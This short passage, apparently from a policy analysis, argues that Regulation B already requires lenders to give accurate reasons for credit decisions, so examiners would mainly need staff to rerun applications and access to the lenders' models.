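Regulation B needs the least new law because it already requires every lender to give accurate reasons, whether or not there is a reasoning trace. Examiners would mainly need staff to rerun applications and access to the models.
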